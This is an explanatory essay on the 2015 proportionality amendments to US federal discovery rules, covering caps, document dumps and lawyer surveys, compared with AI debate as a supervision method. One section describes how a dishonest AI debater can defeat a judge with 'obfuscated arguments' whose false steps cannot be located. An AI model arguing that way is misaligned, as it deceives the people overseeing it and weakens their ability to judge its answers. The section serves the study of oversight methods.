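# Proportionality limits on discovery since 2015 and their lessons for length and cost rules in AI debate

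## How discovery works and how facts get buried in it

Discovery is the pretrial stage of a civil lawsuit, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. It matters most when one side holds nearly all the evidence, as an employer does when a former employee sues over a dismissal. In United States federal courts, discovery is governed by Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. Since December 2015, Rule 26 has limited discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges decide what is proportional by weighing six factors, including the money at stake and the burden of the search.

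One aim of that change was to deal with the quantity of electronic records, according to Chief Justice John Roberts, whom Hedges, Rothstein and Wiggins (2017) quote in *Managing Discovery of Electronic Information*, a guide for federal judges. Quantity is also a problem in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Its designers have also tried word limits and penalties for length. Whether any such limit stops a party from hiding a damaging fact in a mass of material depends a good deal on whether it restricts what a party may ask for, what a party may hand over, or what the decision-maker must read.

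### The tools, and where the caps fall

The requesting party asks for documents, and the producing party must find them and hand them over. In most lawsuits each side is both. Rule 34 lets a party send the other a written request for documents, describing each item or category "with reasonable particularity", and the other side normally has 30 days to respond. Rule 33 covers interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient must answer under oath. Rule 30 covers depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness in person before the trial, under oath and on the record.

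A party may send any other party no more than 25 interrogatories (written questions), counting subparts. Each side may take up to 10 depositions, each limited to one day of seven hours. Judges can raise or lower these limits. Rule 34, which governs document requests, does not cap the number of requests or pages produced, even though these requests produce the most material.

Federal rules also require the parties to disclose some material without a request, but only what the discloser "may use to support its claims or defenses". A company therefore doesn't have to disclose a memo that damages it unless somebody asks for it.

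Judges see little of the material exchanged in discovery. Since 1970 parties have been able to send document requests directly to each other without a court order, and a judge gets involved when they disagree. The court reads only a small selection at trial. At least 30 days beforehand, each side lists the exhibits it expects to offer and the ones it might offer. A huge production therefore overwhelms the opposing lawyer, and it affects the judge or jury only indirectly, because they never see a document that the lawyer failed to find.

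### Why the volume grew, and who pays for it

A paper memo used to sit in a filing cabinet, perhaps with a few copies. Hedges and colleagues explain that drafts and final versions of an electronic memo may be on the hard drives of the author, the reviewers and the recipients, on the company server, on laptops and home computers, on flash drives and on backup tapes. Deleting the file doesn't necessarily get rid of it, and restoring deleted material can be expensive. For email, the guide cites market research from 2017 or earlier in which the average employee sends or receives more than 100 electronic messages per working day, or nearly 2.5 million a year for an organisation of 100 people.

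By default, the producing party pays for its own search. Redish and McNamara (2012), in the George Washington Law Review, trace this to a sentence in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion, *Oppenheimer Fund, Inc. v. Sanders*, which set out a presumption that "the responding party must bear the expense of complying with discovery requests". The opinion is a slightly odd source for a discovery rule. According to the official summary in U.S. Reports, the dispute was over a $16,000 bill for compiling a list of class members, and the Court held that the class-action rule governed that list and the discovery rules did not.

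The producing party spends most of its discovery money on looking through documents. In *My Basic Plan for Document Reviews* (2013), Losey, a lawyer specialising in electronic discovery, put search and review at 60 to 80 percent of the total cost of a typical project. He cited an average of 73 percent from RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of very large companies answering electronic requests. Both figures are more than a decade old, and RAND's companies are hardly typical litigants. The figures also leave out what the receiving party pays its own lawyers to read the documents.

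A producing party can save money by not sorting the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones, which leaves the receiving party to do that work. Something like this happened in *ReedHycalog v. United Diamond*, a 2008 patent case in Texas. The defendants collected a large volume of electronic records from the employees concerned and then, as Lorman's *The Lesson of ReedHycalog v. United Diamond* recounts, reviewed them only for legal privilege and for the right level of confidentiality. The court held that they were also obliged to remove the irrelevant material. A party may produce documents this way just to save money, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

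### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose:

1. A producing party holds 1,000 documents that are relevant to the dispute.
2. It hands over all 1,000, mixed into a production of 10,000 documents in one version of the story and 1,000,000 in the other.
3. The receiving lawyers read 50 documents an hour, and can't tell whether a document is relevant until they have read it.

Reading the first production takes 200 hours, and reading the second takes 20,000, or about ten years for one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year. In both, the producing party has disclosed the same 1,000 relevant documents.

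The two versions differ in the density of the production, meaning the share of it that is relevant, which is 10 percent in the first and 0.1 percent in the second. If R is the number of relevant documents, d the density and v the reading speed, reading everything takes R/(d × v) hours. With R unchanged, reducing the density to a hundredth multiplies the hours by a hundred.

| Production | Density | Hours to read it all | Reading time per relevant document |
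|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents | 10% | 200 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000,000 documents | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 hours |

Few clients will pay for 20,000 hours of review, so it is more realistic to assume a fixed budget. If the receiving side can pay for 200 hours in either case, it can read all of the small production but only 10,000 documents, or 1 percent, of the large one. If those documents come in random order, it should expect to read about 10 of the 1,000 relevant ones, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of reading any particular memo.

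The third assumption is the weak one, because lawyers can search electronic records by keyword. A lawyer who knows a product's internal code name may find the right memo among a million documents within minutes. In 2006, the committee that drafts the federal rules wrote that a party that keeps its records in searchable form should not hand them over in a form that removes or significantly degrades the ability to search them. But searching helps most when the reader has some idea what to look for. Finding a damaging fact that nobody outside the company suspects is much closer to the million-document case in the table.

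### Over-asking and over-producing

A requesting party over-asks when it demands more than the case needs. A producing party over-produces when it hands over more irrelevant material than the request called for. A rule against over-asking does not necessarily restrict over-producing, though it can appear to, since people often discuss both as "too much discovery".

In the same illustration, limiting the number of requests would protect the producing party from repeated searches, but it would not protect the requesting party's reading time. Even if the requesting party could make only one reasonable request, for documents about the design of a certain valve, the producing party could answer with the complete mailboxes of every engineer who worked on it, and the density would still be 0.1 percent. If instead the producing party could hand over only relevant documents, the requesting party's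 lawyers would have 1,000 documents to read and would finish in 20 hours. But they could still send 400 more requests, each requiring the other side to search again.

Rule 33 caps interrogatories at 25, but a party can still bury an answer in a large volume of records. The rule sometimes lets a party answer a written question by pointing to its business records, if working out the answer from them would be about as much trouble for either side. It must specify the records in enough detail for the questioner to locate them as readily as the answering party could. This requirement protects the questioner from having to search a mass of documents, since the cap limits only the number of questions.

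The two excesses tend to occur together, with each side blaming the other's. In 2010 a federal court in Connecticut considered such a dispute, in a suit over the alleged concealment of overvalued real estate investments. According to the law firm K&L Gates's summary, *Trusz v. USB Realty Investors LLC* (2010), the defendants had produced 4,004,183 pages. (At a guessed four pages per document, that is the million-document production above.) The plaintiff called it a document dump, meaning a production so large, unsorted or irrelevant that the other side can't readily find what matters in it. The defendants replied that the plaintiff's overbroad requests had caused the volume. The court said the lawyers could have avoided the problem by conferring with each other to refine the search terms. It ordered them to try to agree on a smaller volume and said it would otherwise appoint a special master,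 an outsider who supervises such matters for the judge.

Courts elsewhere still deal with document dumps. Nguyen (2026) discusses the problem in British Columbia, where judges require disclosure to be "meaningful, reliable, and complete" and also proportionate to the case. A dump can be complete without being meaningful.

### Burying, withholding and destroying

Burying means formally disclosing a damaging fact among so many documents that it is hard to find. The practice is older than email. The drafting committee's notes on the 1980 amendment to Rule 34, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), quote a 1977 American Bar Association report, according to which some litigants deliberately mixed important documents with others "in the hope of obscuring significance". The report described this as "apparently not rare". The notes give no count to support that impression, but the committee still added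 a duty to produce documents as the business keeps them or to sort them by request.

The rules address withholding a document more directly than burying it. A party that withholds a document as legally privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim. A party that objects to a request must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Under Rule 37, a court must treat an "evasive or incomplete" response as a failure to respond. The rule has no equivalent provision for a response that includes far too much, although a judge might be willing to call one evasive.

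A separate provision covers lost electronic records. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be restored or replaced, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable or enter judgment against the party. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) describes a case in which Google's internal chat messages typically vanished after 24 hours, and the company did not suspend the deletion once litigation had begun. It left employees to decide what to keep. The plaintiffs noticed a "curious lack" of chat messages in what they had received, asked about it, and moved for sanctions.

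They could notice because there was a gap. Burying a document leaves no gap for the receiving party to complain of, and the producing party can prove that it handed the document over. A flat limit on the size of productions would be a poor remedy, because a party with room for only 10,000 documents would have a ready excuse for withholding the most damaging one instead of burying it.

### AI debate and the error nobody can locate

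*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which the judge has to read very little. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge declares the winner to be the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, without either listing every merit of every destination. On this view, long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches, and two strong opponents will go straight to the one branch that decides the matter.

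Irving and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with an extreme reading limit. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two opponents who could see the whole image chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. Irving and colleagues thought that legal argument, where experts explain things to juries with no knowledge of the field, was a useful analogy for debate. They also pointed out that, unlike in legal argument, no debater has to defend an assigned side,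 and both may give the same answer.

Debates between people went less well. In late 2019 Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had people debate tricky physics puzzles, with 250 characters for each argument and a target of at most ten minutes' reading for the judge. Each round narrowed to one disputed claim from the round before, so the judge never had much text to decide on. Dishonest debaters found a way to exploit this, which Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true even if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that his answer follows from it, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions he has a large argument with some false steps in it, and neither he nor his opponent knows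 which they are. She knows the conclusion is wrong, but she can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest opponent's long and correct argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built by multiplying two primes. The honest debater argues that it has smaller factors, citing a mathematical test that can establish this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one claim is false. To say reliably which, the honest debater would have to be able to factor RSA-2048. (They doubt that this particular trick would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain why factoring is so much harder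 than the test. They found no such way out for their physics questions.)

A buried memo is hard to find because there is too much to read. A lawyer who opens it will usually see what it is, and the producing party either knows where it is or could find it by searching its own files, so a court can impose a duty on that party. In an obfuscated argument, the liar doesn't know where the flaw is either, so an order to reveal it would be useless, and a tighter word limit doesn't help when every statement is already short. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because someone who checked every step of the physics arguments would presumably find the mistake eventually, just as someone with 20,000 hours would find the memo. But Barnes and Christiano remark that a judge who could check every step wouldn't need a debate. In the RSA-2048 example, more reading time wouldn't help, because the debater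 can read both of the liar's claims in a few seconds and still not know which one to attack.

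## The 2015 amendments and what they left out

Federal judges have been able to cut back disproportionate discovery since 1983, and the committee that drafts the rules reworded the proportionality limit in 1993 and 2000. In 2015 it moved the limit into the sentence that defines what a party may request. It also proposed tighter numerical caps but withdrew them, and it never proposed a cap on how much a party may hand over.

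### From 1983 to the Duke conference

The committee recounted this history in its notes to *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the official text of the 2015 changes. In 1983 it directed judges to limit discovery that was "unduly burdensome or expensive" given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. It put this direction in Rule 26(b)(1), which defines the scope of discovery, or what a party may ask for. It also added Rule 26(g), under which a lawyer who signs a request, response or objection certifies that it is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. The committee had found judges reluctant to limit discovery and wanted them to be "more aggressive" about overuse.

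In 1993 the committee split the paragraph in two and put the proportionality test in the second half, in a list of limitations. It said it did this to avoid renumbering the paragraphs that followed, but in 2015 it conceded that the change may have accidentally softened the rule. The 1993 revision also added two considerations that remain in the rule: how important the discovery is in resolving the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. By 2000 the committee had heard repeatedly that courts were not using the limits as intended, so it added a sentence to the scope paragraph referring to the limits. It called this sentence "otherwise redundant".

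About 200 lawyers, judges and professors met at Duke Law School in May 2010 to assess the civil rules. Campbell (2014), who chaired the advisory committee, wrote in *Report of Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* that they agreed almost unanimously on the remedies for cost and delay: more cooperation between the parties, more proportionality, and earlier and more active management by judges. They also thought the basic structure of the rules was sound. The committee's proposals were published in August 2013 (Judicial Conference of the United States, *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*, 2013). Allman (2015), in *The 2015 Civil Rules Package as Transmitted to Congress*, counted 120 witnesses at three public hearings and more than 2,300 written comments. The committee revised the package in April 2014. The Supreme Court sent it to Congress on 29 April 2015 (Supreme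 Court of the United States, *Letter of Transmittal*, 2015), and it took effect on 1 December.

### The six factors, applied to one request

Rule 26(b)(1) now lets a party obtain "any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defense" if it is also "proportional to the needs of the case". The committee removed an older phrase about information "reasonably calculated to lead to the discovery of admissible evidence". John Koeltl, the judge who led the drafting, explained in a panel discussion, *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2015), that lawyers had come to treat the phrase as a definition of what they could demand. It went back in some form to 1946, when its purpose was to stop lawyers from refusing to answer a question merely because the answer would be hearsay.

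To see how the factors work, suppose a warehouse supervisor sues her former employer for $150,000, alleging that it dismissed her for reporting faulty forklifts. She asks for every email about her that ten managers sent or received over five years. A keyword search finds 45,000. The company's lawyers can review 50 emails an hour at $100 an hour, so the review would take 900 hours and cost $90,000. Suppose also that the judge somehow knows that the emails would raise her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth $15,000 to her. The judge then considers:

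1. **The importance of the issues at stake.** Retaliation for a safety complaint matters to other workers too, which favours the request.
2. **The amount in controversy.** At $150,000, the claim is small for a $90,000 search.
3. **The parties' relative access to relevant information.** The company holds nearly all the emails, and she has no other way to get them.
4. **The parties' resources.** The company has a legal department and she has one lawyer. This favours her, but only somewhat, since the committee warned that a party's wealth does not justify unlimited requests.
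5. **The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues.** The case depends on why the company dismissed her, and some of the emails probably bear on that. Most of the five years' worth probably don't.
6. **Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.** The cost is $90,000 and the benefit about $15,000.

The judge would probably narrow the request, for example to the three managers who decided on the dismissal and the six months around it. If that leaves 4,500 emails, the review takes 90 hours and costs $9,000. If those emails account for 8 of the 10 percentage points, they are worth $12,000 to her, which is more than the review costs. Reviewing the other 40,500 would cost $81,000 and be worth another $3,000 to her.

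Judges don't do this calculation, and the rule doesn't require them to. The committee repeated a caution from 1983 that money is only one factor, and that employment or free speech cases may matter far beyond the amount claimed. If the forklifts had injured people, a judge might well allow more discovery than the arithmetic supports. David Campbell, the committee's chair, told the same panel that judges need not go through every factor, and that the factors are not listed in order of importance.

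The 10-point figure is the least realistic part of the example, because nobody knows what an email is worth before reading it. The committee recognised a version of this problem when it noted that a requesting party may know little about what a search will cost, and a producing party may know little about why the information matters to the other side. The benefit is hardest to estimate when nobody outside the company suspects the document exists.

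The company could also skip the review and hand over all 45,000 emails. That would eliminate nearly all of its costs and its main objection, but leave the supervisor's lawyer with the 900 hours of reading. The sixth factor doesn't specify whose burden counts, so a judge could include the supervisor's, though she would then be arguing that her own request was too burdensome. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2018), a non-binding handbook that judges and practising lawyers helped to write, supports including her burden, because it defines a party's resources to include those it has for "requesting, receiving, and reviewing information".

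### Who has to show that a request is proportional

After the public comments, the committee expanded its explanatory Note on this question. It wrote that the change does not place on the requesting party "the burden of addressing all proportionality considerations". The other side may not refuse discovery "simply by making a boilerplate objection", meaning a stock phrase without supporting facts. Each side supplies what it knows. A party that complains of expense ordinarily has the best information about it, and a party that calls a request important should be able to explain why. The judge then decides based on what both sides supply.

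This divides the work of explaining, but it doesn't settle who loses if neither explanation is convincing. Utah's state courts have a clearer rule, which always requires the requesting party to demonstrate proportionality. Derek Pullan, a Utah judge who helped write it, said on the 2015 panel that he expected much the same outcome in practice, since Utah's rule mostly determines which side speaks first.

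Federal judges soon emphasized different parties' burdens. Allman (2020), in *The Proportionality Principle after the 2015 Amendments*, describes *Carr v. State Farm Mutual*, a Texas ruling from the amendments' first week. The court held that a party resisting discovery must provide "specific information", and added that the requesting party might need to make a showing of its own. A month later, in *Gilead v. Merck*, a California court held that the party seeking discovery must show proportionality "before anything else".

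### Objections, expenses and lost data

Before 2015 a producing party could list several objections to a request and then hand over some documents anyway, which left the requesting party unsure whether anything was missing. The 2015 change to Rule 34 requires the producing party to give specific reasons for an objection and to disclose any withholding. The party can describe its search instead of listing each document, so the forklift company could write that it had searched six months of three managers' email, and the supervisor would know what to contest. The amendment helps against withholding but doesn't stop a company from burying a document among many others, because a company that hands over everything has nothing to disclose.

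Amendments to Rules 16 and 26 that took effect in December 2025 also concern documents that a party withholds. They direct the parties to discuss early in the case when and how each will provide a privilege log, which lists what it withholds as privileged. These amendments don't limit the volume of a production either.

Rule 26(c)(1)(B) covers protective orders, which judges issue to shield a party from undue burden or expense. The 2015 text adds that such an order may deal with "the allocation of expenses". Judges already had this power, and the committee said it was adding the words to stop parties from disputing it. Some participants at Duke had wanted to go much further, with a rule that requesting parties pay the reasonable costs of finding and producing what they ask for. Allman reports that the drafting subcommittee was "not enthusiastic". The committee wrote in its Note that cost-shifting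 should not become common practice and that the responding party would ordinarily still pay. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, nevertheless welcomed the new words as a small step towards the reform it wanted.

The new Rule 37(e), on lost electronic data, replaced a short provision from 2006. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about how much fault a severe sanction required, and in some courts negligence was enough for a judge to tell the jury that it could assume the lost data was unfavourable. According to the committee, companies were spending too much on preserving data for fear of such sanctions. The 2013 draft would have allowed the most severe sanctions without any finding of fault if the loss "irreparably deprived" the other side of a meaningful chance to present its case, but the committee dropped that version after heavy criticism. The final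 rule requires intent for those sanctions. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to an email buried among 45,000 others, because the email isn't lost.

### The caps the committee proposed and withdrew

The 2013 draft would have cut several limits roughly in half and added one for requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. Allman lists the figures.

| | Before 2015 | 2013 proposal | Final rule |
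|---|---|---|---|
| Depositions per side | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Length of an oral deposition | 7 hours | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| Interrogatories | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Requests for admission | No cap | 25 | No cap |
| Document requests | No cap | No cap | No cap |
| Documents handed over | No cap | No cap | No cap |

The law firm Bowman and Brooke, which represents manufacturers, supported the lower limits. The committee said the proposals met "fierce resistance". Opponents argued that the existing limits worked well and that lower ones would cut off discovery that some cases needed. The committee replied that it had never meant to limit discovery unnecessarily, and withdrew all the proposed limits. Campbell wrote that the rest of the package would "function well without them".

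The last two rows of the table matter most for document dumps. The amended Rule 34 still requires a response to "each item or category" requested, however many there are, and sets no limit on how many documents the response may contain. An early draft of the amendments set a presumptive limit on the number of document requests, but the committee dropped it before publication. Bowman and Brooke pointed out to its clients in 2013 that the published draft limited interrogatories and requests for admission but not document requests. None of the versions that Allman describes limits the size of productions.

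Rule 26(g) comes closest to restraining over-production. A lawyer who signs a request or response certifies that it is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome, and the committee wrote that the 2015 change reinforces the duty to consider proportionality in "requests, responses, or objections". A judge could find that producing a million unsorted pages breaches that duty. But someone has to argue this in each case, whereas a party can object to a 26th interrogatory simply because it exceeds the limit of 25.

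### The 2009 survey

Whether discovery was disproportionate in the first place is partly a factual question, and the committee had asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to investigate it before the Duke conference. Lee and Willging (2009), in *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, started with all federal civil cases that ended in the last quarter of 2008. They excluded types with little discovery, such as prisoner and Social Security cases, and any case that lasted less than 60 days. From the rest, they took every case that had gone to trial (529) or been open for four years or more (321), and a random sample of about 16 percent of the other 16,810. They emailed one lawyer on each side where court records gave an address, and 2,690 of the 5,685 lawyers (47.3 percent) replied. Most of the questions were about the lawyer's closed case, and the figures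 below cover cases with some discovery.

| | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of the whole case to one side | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Median share of that cost spent on discovery | 20% | 27% |
| Median amount at stake | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Discovery cost as a share of stakes, median | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Discovery cost as a share of stakes, 95th percentile | 25% | 30.5% |
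| Discovery yielded too little information | 36% | 22.4% |
| Discovery yielded too much information | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Discovery cost too much for the stakes | 23% | 27.2% |

Opponents of the amendment used these results to argue that discovery was already proportional. In the typical case it cost a few percent of what was at stake, and more than half the lawyers on each side called that cost "just the right amount". Campbell instead emphasised that a quarter of the lawyers surveyed thought discovery had cost too much for the stakes. (Between 16 and 18 percent thought it had cost too little.) He also pointed out that in settled cases 35.5 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 39.9 percent of defendants' lawyers said discovery costs had made settlement more likely or had caused it.

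Campbell also relied on other surveys, which had much more negative results. In one by the American Bar Association's litigation section, 78 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 91 percent of defence lawyers agreed that litigation costs were out of proportion in small cases. For large cases, the figures were 33 and 44 percent. Almost half of the respondents from the American College of Trial Lawyers believed that discovery was abused in almost every case. When Lee and Willging put nearly the same statement to their own sample, only 21 percent of lawyers who mainly represent plaintiffs and 16.3 percent of those who mainly represent defendants agreed. The difference is probably due to who answered. Lee and Willging drew their lawyers from court records, while the College's fellows are experienced trial lawyers, who presumably see more of the large, contentious cases.

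For ordinary cases the 2009 survey seems the better evidence, because Lee and Willging started from a known list of cases and asked lawyers what had happened in them. But more than half of the lawyers didn't reply, and Lee and Willging didn't adjust for that because they knew too little about those who hadn't. Medians are also a poor guide to rare, enormous cases, such as one with a production of four million pages.

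The survey also suggests how the withdrawn caps would have worked. In cases with at least one deposition of a non-expert witness, plaintiffs' lawyers reported that their side had taken a median of three, so a limit of five would have made no difference in most cases. The cap on requests for admission would have affected a larger share of the cases that used such requests, since plaintiffs' lawyers reported sending a median of 15 and an average of 22. Based on these figures, a supporter could call the deposition cap harmless, but an opponent could reply that it would restrict only the cases most likely to need more depositions.

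The survey provides little evidence about burying. Few lawyers complained of too much information, and far more plaintiffs' lawyers wanted more than wanted less, which suggests that document dumps were not a common grievance in 2009. But a lawyer who never found a buried memo would have had no reason to report a problem and might have chosen "just the right amount".

### The arguments at adoption

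According to Allman, support for the proportionality change came mainly from corporations, their advocacy groups and the firms that represent them. They argued that discovery cost too much. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *How You Can Voice Your Opinion* called the old scope of discovery "a fundamental cause" of its high costs and burdens. On this view, a company facing a weak claim may settle because discovery would cost more than the settlement. In the 2009 survey, 58.2 percent of lawyers who mainly represent defendants agreed that the cost of federal litigation had made at least one client settle a case it would otherwise not have settled, as did 38.6 percent of those who mainly represent plaintiffs. One such client in a whole career was enough for a lawyer to agree. On the 2015 panel, Pullan estimated that the average computer user had about 100 gigabytes of data in 2008 and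 nearly 1,000 in 2012, and he thought that no system could go on allowing discovery of everything in every case.

Plaintiffs' lawyers thought the change would favour whoever held the evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents them, argued that a company could "simply refuse reasonable discovery requests" and leave the other side to prove that the requests weren't too burdensome. Employment and civil rights plaintiffs had the most to lose, since they often sue for modest sums and the defendant has nearly all the documents. Other critics, among them Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, expected many new objections and motions. One witness at the Phoenix hearing complained that nobody can judge what is proportional until the issues are clearer. Arthur Miller, a law professor who had worked on the 1983 rule, said that even then the evidence of abuse had been "impressionistic".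 He objected to putting up new "stop signs" without better evidence.

These arguments are about asking for too much and refusing to answer. Campbell lists objections to the proportionality change, but none is that a party might receive too much.

The committee kept the change but made some concessions. It moved the importance of the issues ahead of the amount in controversy, so that money would not appear to come first. It added the parties' relative access to information as a factor, and wrote in the Note that the burden of discovery often falls more heavily on the party with more information, "and properly so". The passages on boilerplate objections and on what each party must show were also concessions.

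The committee's broader reply was that the text had changed little. Every factor but one was already in the rules, and since 2000 the scope paragraph had expressly made all discovery subject to them. On the 2015 panel, Chilton Varner, a trial lawyer and former committee member, called the result "a clarification, rather than a sweeping sea change". But Allman points out that the committee's 2013 draft of the Note described the move as a change to "limit the scope of discovery", and that only the final version mentions restoring the factors to their original place.

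The committee persisted with the move through 2,300 comments because, Campbell told the panel, most litigants and many judges had overlooked the factors in their old position and could not miss them in the definition of scope. The new position may also affect who applies the test first. The old wording required courts to limit disproportionate discovery, and the ABA Journal's *Will federal discovery be streamlined?* reported that the new wording would require the parties to comply without waiting for a court. A company can now treat a search as outside the scope of discovery from the start, but companies could also object before 2015, and Rule 26(g) already required them to consider proportionality. After reading the first few months of decisions, Allman found it difficult to identify any result that the move itself had changed, though he believed it had made a real difference in close cases.

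## What changed in practice after 2015

In his report on the federal courts for 2015, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the discovery amendments "may not look like a big deal at first glance, but they are". *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions* (Klonoff, 2018) describes panic among plaintiffs' lawyers and euphoria among defence lawyers, because both expected plaintiffs to get much less discovery. Researchers have since surveyed lawyers, read opinions and counted how often judges apply the new standard. Judges and lawyers seem to discuss proportionality more than they used to, but there is much less evidence that parties request less discovery or that the documents they hand over are more relevant.

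### What lawyers reported in 2019

The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Survey of Counsel Concerning 2015 Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2019) covers most of the 2015 amendments. In January 2019 the institute, part of Duke Law School, and seven legal organisations sent the organisations' members a questionnaire, and 503 lawyers replied. Of these, 180 usually represent plaintiffs, 241 usually defendants, and 82 both about equally. For each amendment, the institute asked how often lawyers or judges did what the amendment calls for, and how this had affected cost and fairness.

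| | All | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial requests or responses always or usually involve proportionality | 53% | 59% | 49% |
| This has saved money | 27% | 10% | 36% |
| This has not changed costs | 52% | 48% | 55% |
| This has increased costs | 21% | 42% | 9% |
| The effect is fair or very fair | 31% | 11% | 43% |
| The effect is unfair or very unfair | 22% | 54% | 4% |
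| Parties always or usually ask first for the most important material | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| Parties always or usually give specific grounds for objecting | 37% | 17% | 48% |
| Parties seldom or never disclose what they withheld | 49% | 61% | 42% |
| Courts always or usually make the requesting party show proportionality first | 33% | 53% | 21% |
| Courts always or usually shift some discovery costs to the requesting party | 8% | 13% | 5% |

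The two sides' answers on cost don't necessarily conflict. A company saves money by searching three mailboxes instead of ten, while the employee's lawyer spends more writing letters and filing motions to get the other seven.

The gap on fairness is 50 percentage points. Of the lawyers who represent both sides about equally, 41 percent called the effect fair and 6 percent unfair, which is very close to the defence lawyers' answers. Only 78 of them answered the question, and they may well handle different kinds of cases from lawyers who mainly sue employers, so their answers can't be treated as a neutral verdict. One respondent who represents low-wage employees wrote that the test works against them. A year's wages is a lot to such a client but a modest sum in dollars, so a search looks expensive when a judge compares its cost with the amount at stake. Another respondent, who favoured the amendments,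 credited proportionality with curtailing "fishing expeditions" and forcing plaintiffs' lawyers to make more focused requests.

Lawyers on the two sides agreed more in their answers about requests. Only about one in six on each side said that parties usually ask first for what matters most and broaden the request later if necessary. One lawyer's comment suggests a reason. The lawyer wrote that judges "split the baby" so often that he or she must constantly decide whether to request what the case needs or "ask for twice as much with the hopes I get what I need". If a judge tends to halve requests, a party does better by over-asking, however strict the standard is on paper.

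In 2015 the committee amended Rule 34 to require parties to disclose when they are withholding material, and the answers on withholding suggest that many parties ignore this duty. Even among defence lawyers, whose clients probably withhold more, 42 percent said that parties seldom or never disclose it. Another respondent, who was positive about the amendments overall, wrote that many parties still make blanket objections until someone reminds them of the new requirements. Some of the "seldom" answers might not indicate violations, though, because a party that withholds nothing has nothing to disclose.

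Few lawyers said that courts regularly order cost-shifting. Just over half chose "no change", and 40 percent chose "seldom" or "never". The committee said it wanted roughly this result when it added the words about allocating expenses. Yet 40 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers called the effect of those words unfair, three times as many as said that courts usually issue such orders. They may have been thinking of how the threat of an order affects negotiations. One critic of the amendments complained that new arguments about cost-shifting and proportionality only delay the resolution of disputes.

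### How much weight the survey can bear

The institute asked about the amendments' "effect on the frequency" of each practice, and offered the answers "always", "usually", "no change", "seldom" and "never". Four of these describe how often a practice occurs, while "no change" describes whether its frequency has changed. If lawyers in a district discussed proportionality in every case both before and after 2015, "always" and "no change" are both correct. "No change" would also be correct in a district where lawyers have never discussed it.

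The share of lawyers who regularly encounter such discussions could therefore be anywhere from 53 percent, if none of those who chose "no change" work where the discussions are usual, to 80 percent, if all of them do. By the same reasoning, the share who regularly encounter parties that ask first for the most important material could be anywhere from 17 to 63 percent. Neither range shows whether the practice became more common after 2015.

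Several respondents complained about the answer options. One, from Connecticut, would often have chosen "not applicable", because judges there already require both sides in employment cases to hand over certain core documents. The mismatch between question and options is most obvious where the institute asked whether the lawyer or the opponent had used technology-assisted review, in which software helps find or rank relevant documents. Twenty-eight percent answered "no change".

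The sample is also a problem, because the lawyers chose whether to reply and the institute gives no response rate. The organisations included the American Association for Justice and Lawyers for Civil Justice, which had argued for opposite sides while the committee was drafting the amendments. Members who felt strongly were presumably more likely to answer. The overall figures also depend on how many lawyers from each side replied. If the institute had weighted plaintiffs' and defence lawyers equally and left out those who represent both, 29 percent would have called the effect of the proportionality rule unfair, instead of 22 percent.

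The comparison between the two sides is more useful than the totals because it doesn't depend on that mix. We can be fairly confident that many more plaintiffs' lawyers than defence lawyers in these organisations disliked the change, but much less confident about what share of all federal litigators did.

### A second survey, with 91 replies

A month later the institute tried a better method. For its *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019), it contacted a national random sample of lawyers whose federal cases had ended in the last quarter of 2018 and asked each about that case. Many of the questions resembled those Lee and Willging had asked ten years earlier, so the answers might have supported a comparison of discovery before and after the amendments. But only 91 lawyers replied, which the institute considered too few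 for meaningful conclusions.

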